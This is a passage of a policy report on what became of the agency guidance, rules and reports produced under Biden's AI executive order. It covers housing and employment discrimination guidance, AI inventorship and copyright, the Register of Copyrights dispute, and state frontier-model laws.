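A landlord who hires a screening company is still responsible for the decision. HUD advised landlords to publish their criteria and check for themselves whether a negative record disqualifies someone. A rejection letter should be specific, giving the score the landlord required and the applicant's own. Applicants should be able to correct errors, such as a record that belongs to someone with a similar name. They should also be able to explain why an accurate record is irrelevant, for example, if they were evicted after losing a job but have since found another.

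In HUD's view, a screening company can also be liable if it contributes to a discriminatory decision, even when the landlord makes the final choice. HUD advised companies to test their models for unequal results and error rates, let landlords adjust the criteria, and set any defaults to the least exclusionary option.

The law on screening companies' liability was not settled. Two federal trial courts had accepted that such companies could be liable in some circumstances, but one of those courts later found that the plaintiff had not proved the company made housing unavailable.

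Much of HUD's advice also went beyond what the Fair Housing Act clearly requires. For example, HUD advised landlords to publish their screening criteria, which the act does not expressly require. HUD put requirements and recommendations in the same part of the document and often used "should" for both, so a small landlord could have trouble telling them apart.

### Housing advertisements

HUD issued separate guidance on online advertising on the same day. An advertiser can choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, but the platform's software decides which of those people see it. A landlord who wants to reach everyone may still reach mostly one group. In a news release reprinted by Compliance Alliance, HUD also warned about showing people content that discourages them and charging different amounts to deliver advertisements.

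Agencies had dealt with this problem before the order. In 2022 the Justice Department settled a lawsuit with Meta over how the company's software chose audiences for housing advertisements, and Meta agreed to change the system.

### Workers

The Labor Department's April 2024 guide for federal contractors said that they remain responsible for discrimination caused by the hiring software they buy. If the software rejects one group much more often than others, the contractor may have to show that the software's tests are relevant to the job.

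Software that tracks keystrokes might count workers as idle while they wait for a task or take a short break. A second Labor Department document explained that employers may still have to pay for that time, because workers can be at work without being visibly active.

The department published its principles for employers on 16 May 2024, 19 days after the deadline, and added more detailed advice in October. The principles cover job displacement and encourage employers to retrain workers or help them move to other jobs. The contractor guide, which Stanford HAI had accepted in place of the principles, does not cover displacement.

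The principles were voluntary, and the order had asked agencies only to consider encouraging employers to adopt them. In April the White House announced that agencies were starting work to require employers that receive federal money to follow them, where the law allowed, but no such requirement seems to have followed.

There was even less evidence of work on a related task about police recruitment. The White House said that the Office of Personnel Management had shared advice with law enforcement agencies on hiring technical experts and training staff to use AI, but Stanford HAI found no other evidence of this.

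### State-run benefits

States run many benefit programmes with federal money, including food assistance. The order directed the Agriculture Department to issue guidance on using software in such programmes. The guidance was meant, among other things, to help states identify when people denied benefits could appeal to a person, and to let officials check how the software reached a decision in an individual case.

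The order required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) only to publish a plan. The plan applied the risk categories for federal agencies' own AI to state benefits and listed topics the department might write guidance on later. It met the requirement but left much of the practical advice unwritten. Both departments published on 29 April 2024, so states had less than nine months to act on the documents before the order ended.

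### The binding rules

HHS issued the broadest binding rule in this area in May 2024, under the nondiscrimination section of the Affordable Care Act. The rule requires most hospitals and many other health providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

A well-known example is a formula for kidney function that adjusted its result for Black patients. The adjustment could make their kidneys appear healthier than they were and delay a transplant. A hospital that still used the formula would have to identify it and address the risk.

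The duty to look for such tools is narrower than HUD's advice to landlords because it covers only inputs that measure a protected characteristic, not other data that may stand in for it. The rule's general ban on discrimination still applies to tools that use such stand-in data. HHS proposed the rule in 2022, so it did not originate with the order.

HHS also finalised a rule that requires developers of certified health software to tell users how predictive tools work and how they were tested. In December 2025 it proposed removing much of this requirement.

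Six financial regulators, including the CFPB, jointly issued a binding rule on software that estimates the value of homes. If an estimate is too low, a buyer may not get a large enough mortgage. Lenders must adopt controls that keep estimates reliable, protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples, and comply with anti-discrimination law. The rule does not set a maximum error or prescribe a test for bias. Congress had called for such standards in 2010, while Biden only encouraged regulators to act on bias in home valuation.

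The FTC also acted on its own authority. In March 2024 it issued a rule that prohibits impersonating businesses or government agencies, with or without AI. It proposed extending the ban to impersonating individuals but seems not to have finalized the extension.

### Consumer credit

In 2022 and 2023, before the order was issued, the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from explaining why they refused someone credit. A lender has to give the specific reasons, even if they are not on the bureau's sample form.

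In January 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that background check companies, including those that screen tenants, must keep false, incomplete and outdated information out of their reports. Stanford HAI counted this towards the order's requirement on housing, although the order did not require the bureau to take part.

### The criminal justice report

In December 2024, the Justice Department published its report on AI in policing, courts and prisons. The report covers surveillance and identification, forensic analysis, crime prediction, and tools that estimate whether someone will reoffend or miss a court date. The department recommended testing all these tools before use, keeping people responsible for decisions, and being open about how agencies use these tools.

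If police have patrolled one district heavily, they will have recorded more crime there, and crime prediction software that learns from those records may send them back. The report could not require local police to change their methods, since most answer to state or local governments.

### Legal force and later history

| Text | Legal force | Did the order require it? | What happened after January 2025 |
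|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant screening (HUD) | Guidance | Yes | Not in the published withdrawal notices; current status unclear |
| Housing advertisements (HUD) | Guidance | Yes | Withdrawn in September 2025 |
| Hiring by federal contractors (Labor) | Guidance | Yes | Lost its main legal basis in January 2025 |
| Wages and hours (Labor) | Guidance | Yes | The wage law it explains still applies |
| Principles for employers (Labor) | Voluntary advice | Yes | No binding version apparent |
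| State-run benefits (Agriculture and HHS) | Guidance and a plan | Yes | OMB replaced the federal AI rules they drew on |
| Health nondiscrimination (HHS) | Binding rule | No | Provision on decision tools apparently still in force |
| Home valuation (six regulators) | Binding rule | No, only encouraged action | Took effect in October 2025 |
| Background checks (CFPB) | Guidance | No, only encouraged it | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
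| AI in criminal justice (Justice) | Report | Yes | Imposed no duties |

The contractor guide lost most of its force on 21 January 2025, when Trump revoked a 1965 order that barred federal contractors from discriminating by race or sex. Contractors still have to follow general employment law. The EEOC removed its own advice on AI from its website the same month.

Lawsuits over the health rule have focused on its treatment of gender identity rather than its provision on decision tools.

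### Was the guidance new policy in disguise?

Critics argued that agencies were using guidance to make policy without going through the rulemaking process. Gibbs (2025), then a senior HUD official, wrote in the September 2025 memo *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* that agencies can use guidance to try to bind the public "without adequate accountability". He withdrew nine documents, including the one on advertising. HUD would now issue guidance only if it was necessary and reduced the burden of complying with the law.

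Landlords also had practical objections. The National Apartment Association's *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates* lists ending the requirement to assess each applicant individually among changes to streamline screening. Individual assessment takes time, especially for an owner with hundreds of applicants.

Supporters replied that the guidance explained duties landlords already had. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) called it a "desperately needed clarification" in *HUD Takes Aim at Discriminatory Practices by Tenant Screening Companies*. The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC, 2026) acknowledged that the withdrawn documents were not binding but wrote that landlords and advocates had used them as benchmarks.

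The critics have a fair point about some of the detailed recommendations, which HUD could have separated more clearly from legal duties. Their argument against the three-step test is weaker, because HUD had adopted that test in a 2013 regulation after public comment, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

HUD's reasons for the withdrawal were also very general. Its formal notice, *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026), includes no specific criticism of the advertising guidance. HUD also did not explain why it withdrew that document but did not list the tenant-screening guidance issued the same day. A second notice, described by Williams (2026) in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*, covers 13 more documents but also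 omits the tenant-screening guidance.

HUD has withdrawn the earlier advice on criminal records that its tenant-screening guidance relied on, so the guidance has lost much of its basis even if it formally remains in effect.

### The April 2025 order on disparate impact

Trump made the larger change on 23 April 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14281. The order directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" as far as possible, according to the National Apartment Association's *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*.

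HUD told its staff in September 2025 to prioritize cases with clear evidence of intentional discrimination. The law-firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor concluded that new disparate-impact claims were unlikely under the current administration. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money. In January 2026 HUD proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act (HUD 2026). The CFPB had proposed a similar change for lending in November 2025. Cooley's *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act’s Steering Prohibition* describes a coordinated shift among regulators towards cases about intent.

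HUD (2026) made its fullest legal argument in August, when it proposed removing disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. It argued that these organisations have to examine results by race to know whether they are at risk, and may then favour some groups to even out the numbers. The Constitution generally forbids this. HUD also argued that the rules are costly and confusing.

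The concern about quotas is reasonable, but there are other ways to reduce a disparity. For example, a landlord could check every applicant's record of past rent payments instead of requiring a minimum credit score. That might narrow the gap between groups without treating any applicant differently because of race.

Requiring proof of intent makes discrimination involving AI especially hard to challenge. A landlord may buy screening software without wanting to discriminate or knowing that it rejects one group more often. Without disparate-impact claims, rejected applicants would have to prove that someone meant to exclude them or knowingly used a stand-in for race. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that HUD's January proposal may narrow one of the few remaining ways to address structural barriers to housing.

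HUD's two proposals would have different effects in court. If HUD repealed its Fair Housing Act regulation, tenants could still bring disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision would still apply. The August proposal would end such claims under the federal funding law behind it, because private plaintiffs already cannot bring them and the government could no longer enforce the repealed rules. HUD seems not to have finalised either proposal. Comments on the second closed in October 2026.

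### Enforcement and the states

It is unclear whether any agency brought a case that relied on the 2024 guidance. An agency would still have to prove a violation of a law or regulation, so the guidance could only support its argument.

The best-known cases began before the order. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit alleging that its software automatically rejected older applicants. In 2022 tenants sued SafeRent, a screening company, over scores that they said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a court approved the agreement in November 2024. By then the lawsuit had influenced HUD's guidance, which cited the proposed settlement as an example of not using credit scores for voucher holders.

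States can still enforce their own laws, but HUD helps pay for many of their investigations into housing discrimination. HUD's September 2025 instructions barred state and local agencies from pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to American Banker's *Democratic AGs sue HUD over fair housing guidance*. Democratic attorneys general challenged the instructions in federal court in California in March 2026.

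In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued their own guidance, which said that federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them. The National Fair Housing Alliance, or NFHA (2026), welcomed the guidance.

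## What guidance appeared on AI, patents and copyright?

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published the two pieces of guidance that Biden ordered, both ahead of their deadlines. One explained when people can patent inventions they make with AI, and the other which AI inventions qualify for patents. The Trump administration replaced the first in November 2025. The Copyright Office, which the order had no authority over, did the main work on copyright and published three reports. The recommendations to the president that were supposed to follow seem never to have been made. Trump tried to dismiss the head of the Copyright Office the day after the third report came out, but the courts have so far let her stay.

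### Who counts as an inventor

A US patent has to name its inventors. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, named his AI system DABUS as the inventor on two applications. In 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled against him because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The court did not decide what happens when a person invents something with AI's help.

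The Patent Office took up that question in February 2024 in USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). Using AI does not rule out a patent, but at least one person must have contributed significantly to every claim. (Claims are the numbered statements that define what a patent covers.) To judge this, examiners were to use three factors from a 1998 case, *Pannu v. Iolab*. An inventor must:

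1. contribute significantly to the invention's conception or, in some unpredictable fields, to the experiment that completes it
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention
3. do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors

Someone who fails any of the three is not an inventor. Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

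Courts had used the Pannu factors to decide which of several people counted as inventors. The Patent Office extended them to one person working with an AI system. Under its guidance, giving the system a problem is not enough to make someone an inventor, although carefully constructing a prompt might be. Recognising that an output is useful is not necessarily enough either. A person who trains a system to solve a specific problem may be an inventor, but someone who merely owns the system is not.

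### Ruth and Morgan's transaxle

The office published two worked examples. In one, researchers developing a cancer drug start from compounds an AI system has identified and chemically modify one of them. IPKat (2024), an intellectual property blog, describes the other, which has five scenarios about Ruth and Morgan, the owners of a remote-control car business. They use a free online AI system, Puerto5, to design a transaxle, which combines the gearbox and the axle.

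At first they ask Puerto5 for a design and accept what it produces. They are not inventors, because they have only posed a problem and recognised a good answer. Puerto5 cannot be an inventor either, so nobody can patent the design.

Ruth and Morgan later alter another of Puerto5's designs enough to create a new one, which claim 3 covers. Puerto5 then suggests making the casing from aluminium. Claim 4 covers "the transaxle of claim 3" with an aluminium casing (reproduced in law school slides by McCrackin, 2024). The only new detail in claim 4 came from the AI system, but Ruth and Morgan are still its inventors, because a claim that refers to an earlier claim includes everything in that earlier claim. One substantial human contribution can therefore support several claims whose other details came from AI.

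The rule was hard to enforce because the patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and an examiner rarely sees how they worked. A company accused of infringing a patent would have a better chance of learning how the inventors used AI, since it could demand their prompts in court.

### The November 2025 replacement

On 28 November 2025 USPTO's new director, John Squires, rescinded the 2024 guidance in full. In *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), he compared AI systems to laboratory equipment. He reasoned that an AI system cannot be a joint inventor, so the Pannu factors for joint inventorship do not apply when only one person is involved, though they still apply when several people are.

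The test for a single person is now conception alone, which means their idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research or experimentation.

Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) links the change to Trump's January 2025 order to review Biden's AI policies. Patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions. They think that the law has not changed, but that the office wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

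The wording does not make it obvious that the new test is easier. The 2024 guidance required a person to contribute significantly to an invention, and now a person must have conceived all of it. But Squires also wrote that AI systems can "generate ideas" and still be tools, which suggests that someone who adopts an AI system's idea might count as having conceived it.

Suppose Ruth had worked alone and accepted Puerto5's first design. She could describe every part of the transaxle after reading the output, but she had only a general goal when she typed the prompt, which the 2025 guidance still treats as insufficient. The guidance has no worked examples, so it does not settle her case.

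Neither version of the guidance binds the courts, and no court appears to have decided how much a person can leave to AI and still be the inventor. A company that gets a patent under a generous reading could lose it later.

### Which AI inventions qualify

The second piece of guidance came out on 17 July 2024, nine days before its deadline. It covers eligibility, or whether an invention is the kind of thing that can be patented. Courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics, which can make AI inventions hard to patent because a model is largely mathematics.

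The guidance keeps the existing test, named after the Supreme Court cases *Alice* and *Mayo*. An examiner first asks whether a claim includes an abstract idea. If it does, the examiner asks whether the claim as a whole puts the idea to practical use, for instance by improving a technology. A claim that fails this second step can still qualify if it adds something inventive beyond routine steps.

WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Guidance Update on Subject Matter Eligibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the office added three examples. One has three claims about neural networks that detect anomalies:

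- **A chip with a particular arrangement of circuits** is eligible, because the claim covers hardware and includes no abstract idea.
- **A method of training a network with standard algorithms, finding anomalies in data and reporting them** is not eligible. It amounts to doing mathematics on a computer.
- **A method that finds malicious traffic on a computer network, discards it and blocks its source** is eligible, because it makes the network more secure.

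The last two methods use similar mathematics, so an applicant's best approach is to claim what the AI system improves. According to Sughrue Mion's *USPTO Issues Guidance Update on Patent Subject Matter Eligibility*, the update announced no new practice or procedure. It still met the order's requirements, which left the content largely to the USPTO director.

In April 2025 the Federal Circuit ruled in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not eligible for a patent. That September, however, a Patent Office panel including Squires overturned a rejection of claims on a way to train a model on new tasks without losing what it had already learned. The panel treated this as an improvement in how the model itself works. Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions* concludes that the office's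 2025 documents built on the July 2024 update and in some respects widened eligibility.

The office also issued guidance in April 2024 for lawyers and others who use AI tools in its proceedings. It mostly restated existing duties. A person has to sign each filing and is responsible for checking it, including any citations an AI tool supplied. Lawyers also have to protect clients' secrets, which they could expose by typing an unpublished invention into a chatbot.

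### Why Biden could not instruct the Copyright Office

The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, which is in the legislative branch. Its director, the Register of Copyrights, is Congress's main adviser on copyright. The Librarian of Congress appoints the Register, and the president appoints the Librarian with the Senate's consent.

The Copyright Office had started an AI study before Biden signed the order. Section 5.2(c)(iii) therefore required the Patent Office's director to consult the Register of Copyrights and recommend executive actions on copyright to the president. The recommendations were due on 26 July 2024 or 180 days after the Copyright Office published its study, whichever was later.

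The study came out in parts, so it is unclear when the 180 days began. The deadline was 27 January 2025 if they began with the first part, or 5 November 2025 if they began with the third. The director appears never to have made the recommendations, but both dates fell after Trump revoked the order, the earlier one by a week.

### Digital replicas

The first report, from July 2024, covers realistic fake images, videos and recordings of real people. Copyright offers victims little help because it protects works such as songs and photographs, not a person's face or voice. State laws vary, and many apply only to commercial uses or to famous people.

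The Copyright Office recommended a federal law to protect everyone, famous or not, from unauthorised digital replicas for at least their lifetime. People would be liable for knowingly distributing an unauthorised replica, but not for making one. Online platforms would avoid liability if they removed replicas promptly after a complaint. People could license their likeness for a limited time but could not sell the rights outright.

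The office did not recommend protecting artistic style, since copyright has always left artists free to imitate each other's styles.

### Works made with AI

The US Copyright Office published its second report on AI on 29 January 2025, nine days after President Trump revoked the executive order. The office concluded that existing law was adequate. Under that law, a work needs a human author, and using AI as a tool does not remove protection from what the person created.

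The Copyright Office decided that writing a detailed prompt does not by itself make someone the author of the output, because prompts alone give users too little control with the technology then available. It tested a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed or pose, so the AI system filled these in, and it also added an out-of-place human hand. Running the same prompt again can produce a very different picture.

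Users can still own the copyright to part of the result. If an artist uploads a drawing that remains visible in the output, copyright covers that drawing. It can also cover the way someone selects, arranges or edits AI material.

The argument about control is convincing for a single prompt but less so when someone revises an image hundreds of times. The office compared such revision to repeatedly rolling dice, but a user who corrects one detail at a time has more influence over the result than a gambler does.

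In March 2025, in another case brought by Thaler, the appeals court in Washington agreed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. The appeals court's ruling has little bearing on prompts, because Thaler had listed his AI system as the only author.

### Training and fair use

The third report, released on 9 May 2025 in a pre-publication version, addresses whether developers can train models on copyrighted works without permission. Training involves copying the works, so developers usually rely on fair use, a defence that courts assess using four factors.

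| Factor | The Copyright Office's view |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Training often serves a new purpose, but less so if the model produces similar works for the same audience. Knowingly using pirated copies counts against the developer. |
| Nature of the work | Copying novels or films is harder to defend than copying factual or functional works. |
| Amount copied | Copying whole works counts against fair use, but less so if training requires it and safeguards stop the model from reproducing them. |
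| Effect on the market | Harm can include lost sales, lost licence fees and competition from large amounts of AI content. |

The Copyright Office concluded that some AI training is probably fair use and some probably needs a licence. It considered the fair use defence strong for research that does not compete with the original works, but weak for a company that uses pirated books to build a competing commercial product. It preferred to let licensing deals develop without government intervention for the time being.

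It also rejected the argument that a model learns from books just as a student does. Developers make exact copies of the books, while a student remembers them imperfectly, and a model can produce text far faster than a student can.

The most disputed idea is market dilution. If AI systems produce thousands of romance novels, human novelists may sell fewer books even if no AI novel copies any of theirs. The Copyright Office acknowledged that this idea was new. Critics reply that copyright protects particular works from copying and does not protect authors from competition. The office's reading is still at least plausible, since the fourth fair use factor concerns harm to a work's market, and the competing novels would exist partly because the developer copied the originals.

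### How courts have treated the reasoning on training

The report does not bind judges, and the first rulings after it were split. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He dismissed the worry about competing books, comparing it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write creates more competition. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

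Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same federal district, took nearly the opposite view of dilution, which he thought would often defeat a fair use defence. He still ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered no meaningful evidence that their sales had suffered. Chhabria's approach is close to the Copyright Office's, but authors will need sales data to benefit from it.

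In February 2025, before the report came out, a judge in a third case rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing research tool. Ross's AI system did not generate text, so the case is an imperfect guide to chatbots. Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026) lists the appeal among those that could produce the year's most significant copyright rulings.

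### The attempt to dismiss the Register

Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025. The Copyright Office released its report on AI training the next day, and on 10 May a White House official told the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, by email that her position was terminated. Trump named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian, and Blanche named another Justice Department official as acting Register.

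Perlmutter sued, alleging that Trump wanted her removed because he disagreed with the report. The timing supports her claim, but Hayden was dismissed a day before the report came out, which suggests that Trump may also have wanted new leadership at the Library for other reasons.

A district judge refused to protect Perlmutter's job as Register of Copyrights during the case, but a divided D.C. Circuit did so in September 2025 in *Perlmutter v. Blanche*. In an opinion supporting that decision, two judges reasoned that only the Librarian of Congress can dismiss the Register, and that Blanche was probably not a lawful acting Librarian because the law Trump used to appoint him covers only an "Executive agency". They cited more than a dozen provisions in which Congress listed the Library separately from such agencies.

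The government replied in its application to the Supreme Court, *Blanche v. Perlmutter* (2025), that earlier rulings treat the Librarian and the Register as executive officers. This is its best argument, since registering copyrights looks more like carrying out a law than advising Congress. But an official can do executive work without belonging to an "Executive agency" as the statute defines it, so Blanche's appointment may still be invalid.

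The Supreme Court waited to act on Trump's bid to remove Perlmutter until it had decided two other cases about dismissals. On 29 June 2026 it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal, but in *Trump v. Cook* it preserved the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. The next day it refused to let Trump remove Perlmutter while her case continues, and stressed that it was not ruling on the merits, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026).

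Both sides have since returned to the appeals court. Perlmutter filed a brief on 31 August arguing that *Cook* should protect her too (Robertson 2026, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*). The administration disagrees (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). Two senior House Democrats supported her in a September brief (Morelle and Raskin 2026, *Brief of Ranking Member of the Committee on House Administration Joseph Morelle*), and the court had not yet scheduled oral argument at that point. The district judge has also asked for more briefing on whether to decide the case without a trial (Reid 2026, *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*).

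Congress may change the Register's job before the courts finish. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would end the Librarian's authority over the Copyright Office and have the president appoint the Register with the Senate's consent. An article on Techdirt's *copyright office* page warns that presidential appointment would make the office much more political. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if the Senate does not pass it.

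## Why did some of the work survive the revocation?

Trump cancelled Biden's instructions to agencies, but most of what the agencies had already produced rested on their own legal powers, so it stayed in place until someone removed it. How hard a product was to remove depended mainly on its legal form, which explains much of what happened after January 2025, but not all of it. The new administration kept some products it could have withdrawn in a day, and stopped enforcing others that it could not quickly repeal. Some of the order's ideas also reappeared in state laws and in Trump's 2026 measures.

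### What the revocation did

The order was one of 78 orders and memoranda that Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended any unfinished agency tasks and removed the basis for bodies that existed only because of the order. Biden's White House AI Council, for example, was not among the ten groups that GAO listed as overseeing or advising on federal AI in 2025.

The revocation did not cancel work that agencies had already finished. Section 3(b) of Trump's order, as printed in the Federal Register, directed the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything the government had done under the 78 revoked documents and "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. That instruction would have been pointless if the revocation had already cancelled that work. Section 3(c) gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda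 to cancel, so his review covered the AI memorandum of October 2024.

The underlying legal powers survived too. Biden's order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. In the White House notice *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump told Congress that this emergency remained in effect. Commerce's proposal for cloud companies relied on the emergency declaration.

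Trump also froze new rules when he took office. According to Covington's *President Trump's Executive Orders and Memoranda* (2025), agencies had to withdraw rules that were waiting for publication and consider delaying recently published ones by 60 days. The freeze covered guidance as well. The second H-1B rule had already taken effect on 17 January, so the freeze could not postpone its effective date.

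### The section 5 review

Three days after the revocation, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 5 ordered a separate review of all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under Biden's order. The president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser had to conduct the review, with help from whichever agency heads they considered relevant.

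The test was whether actions "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" a policy of sustaining and enhancing America's global dominance in AI. This standard was loose, since a reviewer had to find only that an action might be an obstacle. It could also favour keeping a product, because the policy's stated purposes include national security, which is a good reason to keep screening orders of synthetic DNA.

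If an action failed the test, the agency had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" it, or propose doing so, as the law allowed. An agency can withdraw its own advice directly but usually has to propose repealing a final rule. Until a repeal was final, agencies had to grant any exemptions the existing rules permitted.

Trump told the reviewers to start immediately but did not set a date for finishing the review or require them to publish anything. The only deadline was for OMB, which had 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise its two memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI. It replaced them ten days late.

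The White House seems never to have published a list of what the reviewers examined or decided, so it is hard to tell whether they approved of a surviving document or never got to it. GAO surveyed the government's AI requirements that year, but officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet its auditors. The science office did send written comments.

Trump later misstated when Biden's order was revoked. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" under Executive Order 14179. But Executive Order 14179 describes Biden's order as already revoked.

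### Durability by legal form

| Legal form | What ends it | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rule | New rulemaking, a court or Congress | H-1B rule of January 2025 | Outlasted the order |
| Proposed rule | Nobody finishes it | Quarterly reports from AI developers | Unfinished |
| Guidance | A notice from the agency | HUD's advice on housing advertisements | Withdrawn |
| Technical document | People stop using it | NIST's generative AI profile | Still in use |
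| Programme with its own statute or funding | Congress or the agency stops supporting it | National AI Research Resource pilot | Continued |

A final rule is hard to undo because repealing it takes a new rulemaking, with reasons that will hold up in court. A proposed rule still needs work from the agency before it takes effect, so an administration that dislikes it can block it by leaving it unfinished.

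Technical documents, by contrast, last because nobody has to enforce them and because companies that have built them into their procedures can keep using their copies whatever the government does.

Some of the work survived because statutes also required it. GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in July 2025, six months after the revocation. Some came from Trump's orders, but many came from five laws that Congress passed between 2020 and 2022. For example, these laws require OMB to update its guidance on agencies' use of AI by 3 April 2027 and then every two years until 2037.

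Statutory protection can also expire. The law requires agencies to list their AI uses for five years from February 2023, so the requirement will lapse in early 2028 unless Congress extends it or OMB continues it on its own.

### Where this explanation fails

Trump could have dropped the DNA screening rules, which were a condition of research grants, but he ordered a replacement that turned out stricter. OMB's memoranda were just as easy to cancel, but the new versions kept most of their structure. Statutes explain why the inventories and some form of guidance survived. No statute explains the survival of the governance boards, which OMB apparently kept because it found them useful.

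An agency can also weaken a final rule without repealing it. Commerce announced that it would not enforce its January 2025 chip export rule, which had much of the effect of a repeal without public comment.

Agencies' direct-hire authority survived, but many of the people they hired in the AI talent surge soon left. NIST's guidance on model misuse stalled as a second draft, even though a technical document should have been safe from the revocation.

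Legal form therefore mostly determines how much effort it takes to remove a document. The administration makes that effort only if it wants to and has time. Finished documents needed no further work, so they survived when the administration neglected them, but neglected drafts did not.

### The 10^26 threshold in state law

California copied one part of the order almost word for word. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Section 4.2(b) of Biden's order has the same phrase. Independent drafters might choose the same round number but would be unlikely to word it identically.

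The phrase reached SB 53 through an earlier bill, SB 1047. That 2024 bill used the same wording and added a condition that training cost more than $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, according to a later Assembly analysis.

Most of the rest only resembles the order. California's definition covers models "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, which is closer to the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act than to the order. The definition does not depend on whether a model has dangerous abilities, and it has no lower threshold for biological models.

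The duties also differ. Biden wanted developers to report to Commerce in confidence, including their plans for future training. California makes them publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest parallel to Commerce's abandoned quarterly reports, though there is no sign that California took the idea from them.

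New York adopted the order's wording indirectly, through California's law. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined a threshold of 10^26 "computational operations" with a $100 million cost test, but legislators then adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also changed the test for large developers to one based on revenue (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The version signed in December 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

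The states that copied the threshold of 10^26 operations also copied its main weakness, which is that it leaves out models trained with less computation. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, as Anthropic has disclosed, California's transparency reports do not have to cover them. The legislature's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

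### Trump's order of June 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tries to identify dangerous models by testing them instead of counting operations. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".

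The threshold is secret, so the order provides for a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

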